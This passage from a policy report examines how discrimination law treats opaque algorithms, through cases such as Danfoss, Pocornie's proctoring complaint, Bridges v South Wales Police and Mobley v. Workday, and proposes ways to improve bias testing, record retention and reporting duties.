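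Group statistics can be enough to create a presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how a Danish employer's pay system set their wages. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that if women showed that they earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an opaque algorithm that rejects one group more often.

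The claimant still has to get the statistics. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The Court found that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. A claimant could make the same argument against a company that refuses to release its bias tests, although the refusal alone may not be enough.

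A Dutch case shows the value and limits of independent testing in such a dispute. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the university's exam-monitoring software often failed to detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, found that her experience and research on face detection were enough to presume discrimination. The university then had to prove otherwise, and used records of her exam sessions to persuade the institute that the software had not disadvantaged her. In October 2023 the institute rejected that part of her complaint but criticised how the university had handled the complaint.

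General research on face detection helped her shift the burden of proof, but the outcome depended on the records of her own exams. If the university had not kept those records, it might have lost.

### What a passed test is worth in court

A certificate under the AI Act is not a defence to a discrimination claim. According to the Act's preamble, a system's classification as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU laws. Following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity with the Act, but not with equality law. Even under the Act, an authority can order corrective measures for a compliant system if it finds that the system still endangers fundamental rights.

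An employer could still use a good test result as evidence that something other than the software caused a difference in outcomes, or that it had looked for a less harmful tool before buying this one. The result helps most if the test used the employer's version and threshold and included enough people from the claimant's group. But if the employer's own records show that the tool rejected that group far more often than others, a court has little reason to prefer the test result.

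A public authority in Britain can break the law by failing to test a system for bias. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but this did not relieve the force of its equality duty. The court did not find that the software was biased. An independent test would have helped the force meet its duty without access to the training data.

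A police force can also win a case without the court deciding whether its software is fair. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained effective safeguards. The ruling concerned the rules for using the cameras, so it is not evidence that the software makes errors equally often for every group.

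### The United States

The US federal government has largely withdrawn from cases that depend on unequal effects, known as disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then closed its pending investigations of complaints based only on disparate impact, and the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

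Workers can still sue employers themselves under existing laws. But an applicant starts with a few rejection emails, whereas a federal agency can investigate thousands of decisions and demand the data. Independent test results may therefore matter more to private claimants, while fewer public bodies are willing to act on them.

The best-known private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every company rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

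Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the case to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

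None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. After the parties exchange evidence, Workday can ask the judge to undo the preliminary permission, for example by arguing that employers used the tools in ways too different to be handled in a single case.

The case could give outside experts access to real hiring decisions from many employers, which no independent test set for hiring contains. But courts often keep such data confidential, so other applicants and researchers may never see it.

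Some states are giving bias tests a clearer role in court. California's rules on automated hiring and employment decisions, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the tests, their results and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and ignored it may therefore have a weaker defence, even if it holds a certificate.

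### Using reviews to improve tests, and tests to improve reviews

A tester that keeps its test set secret can rerun the test whenever the supplier updates the software. The deployer should also have to consult the existing results before it changes a threshold. Results from a test at several thresholds, like the laboratory's, can roughly predict how a change will affect each group's errors, and a sample of real cases from the following months can show whether the prediction was right.

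Complaints can reveal groups that the test set leaves out. If several people with facial paralysis report that an identity check rejects them, the tester can recruit a new sample of people with the condition to measure the error rate. The tester should not add the complainants' own cases to the test set, because people complain when the system fails them, and their cases would inflate the measured rate. Suppose a system fails for 2% of a group, and the test set contains 300 members of that group, 6 of whom it fails. Adding 20 complainants, all of whom the system rejected, would raise the measured rate to 26 in 320, or about 8%.

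Random checks can help fill the gap in test sets for welfare and fraud detection. When an agency selects people at random, as DUO did after it stopped using its profile, the results do not depend on whom an algorithm or an employee suspected. The results can provide reference labels for a later test, though inspectors can still make mistakes. Collecting cases this way is slow. If 2% of students misused the grant, 10,000 random checks would find about 200 cases, and at DUO's 2014 rate of 2,810 checks a year, those checks would take about three and a half years.

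Deployers also have to keep their records long enough for someone to review them. The AI Act generally requires them to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Algorithm Audit could measure bias in DUO's 2014 decisions only because the data still existed ten years later. A minimum period at least as long as the time limit for bringing a discrimination claim would be more useful, with strict limits on who can see the records.

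Finally, someone must have a duty to act on the results. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a gap found in a laboratory may not count as an incident. A separate rule could require a public body to send adverse bias test results to its regulator within 15 days and publish them within, say, three months. If the body kept using the system at the same threshold, it would have to explain why and provide evidence. Under such a rule, British police chiefs could still have reversed the higher threshold in 2024, but they would have had to defend the decision publicly while there was time to change it.
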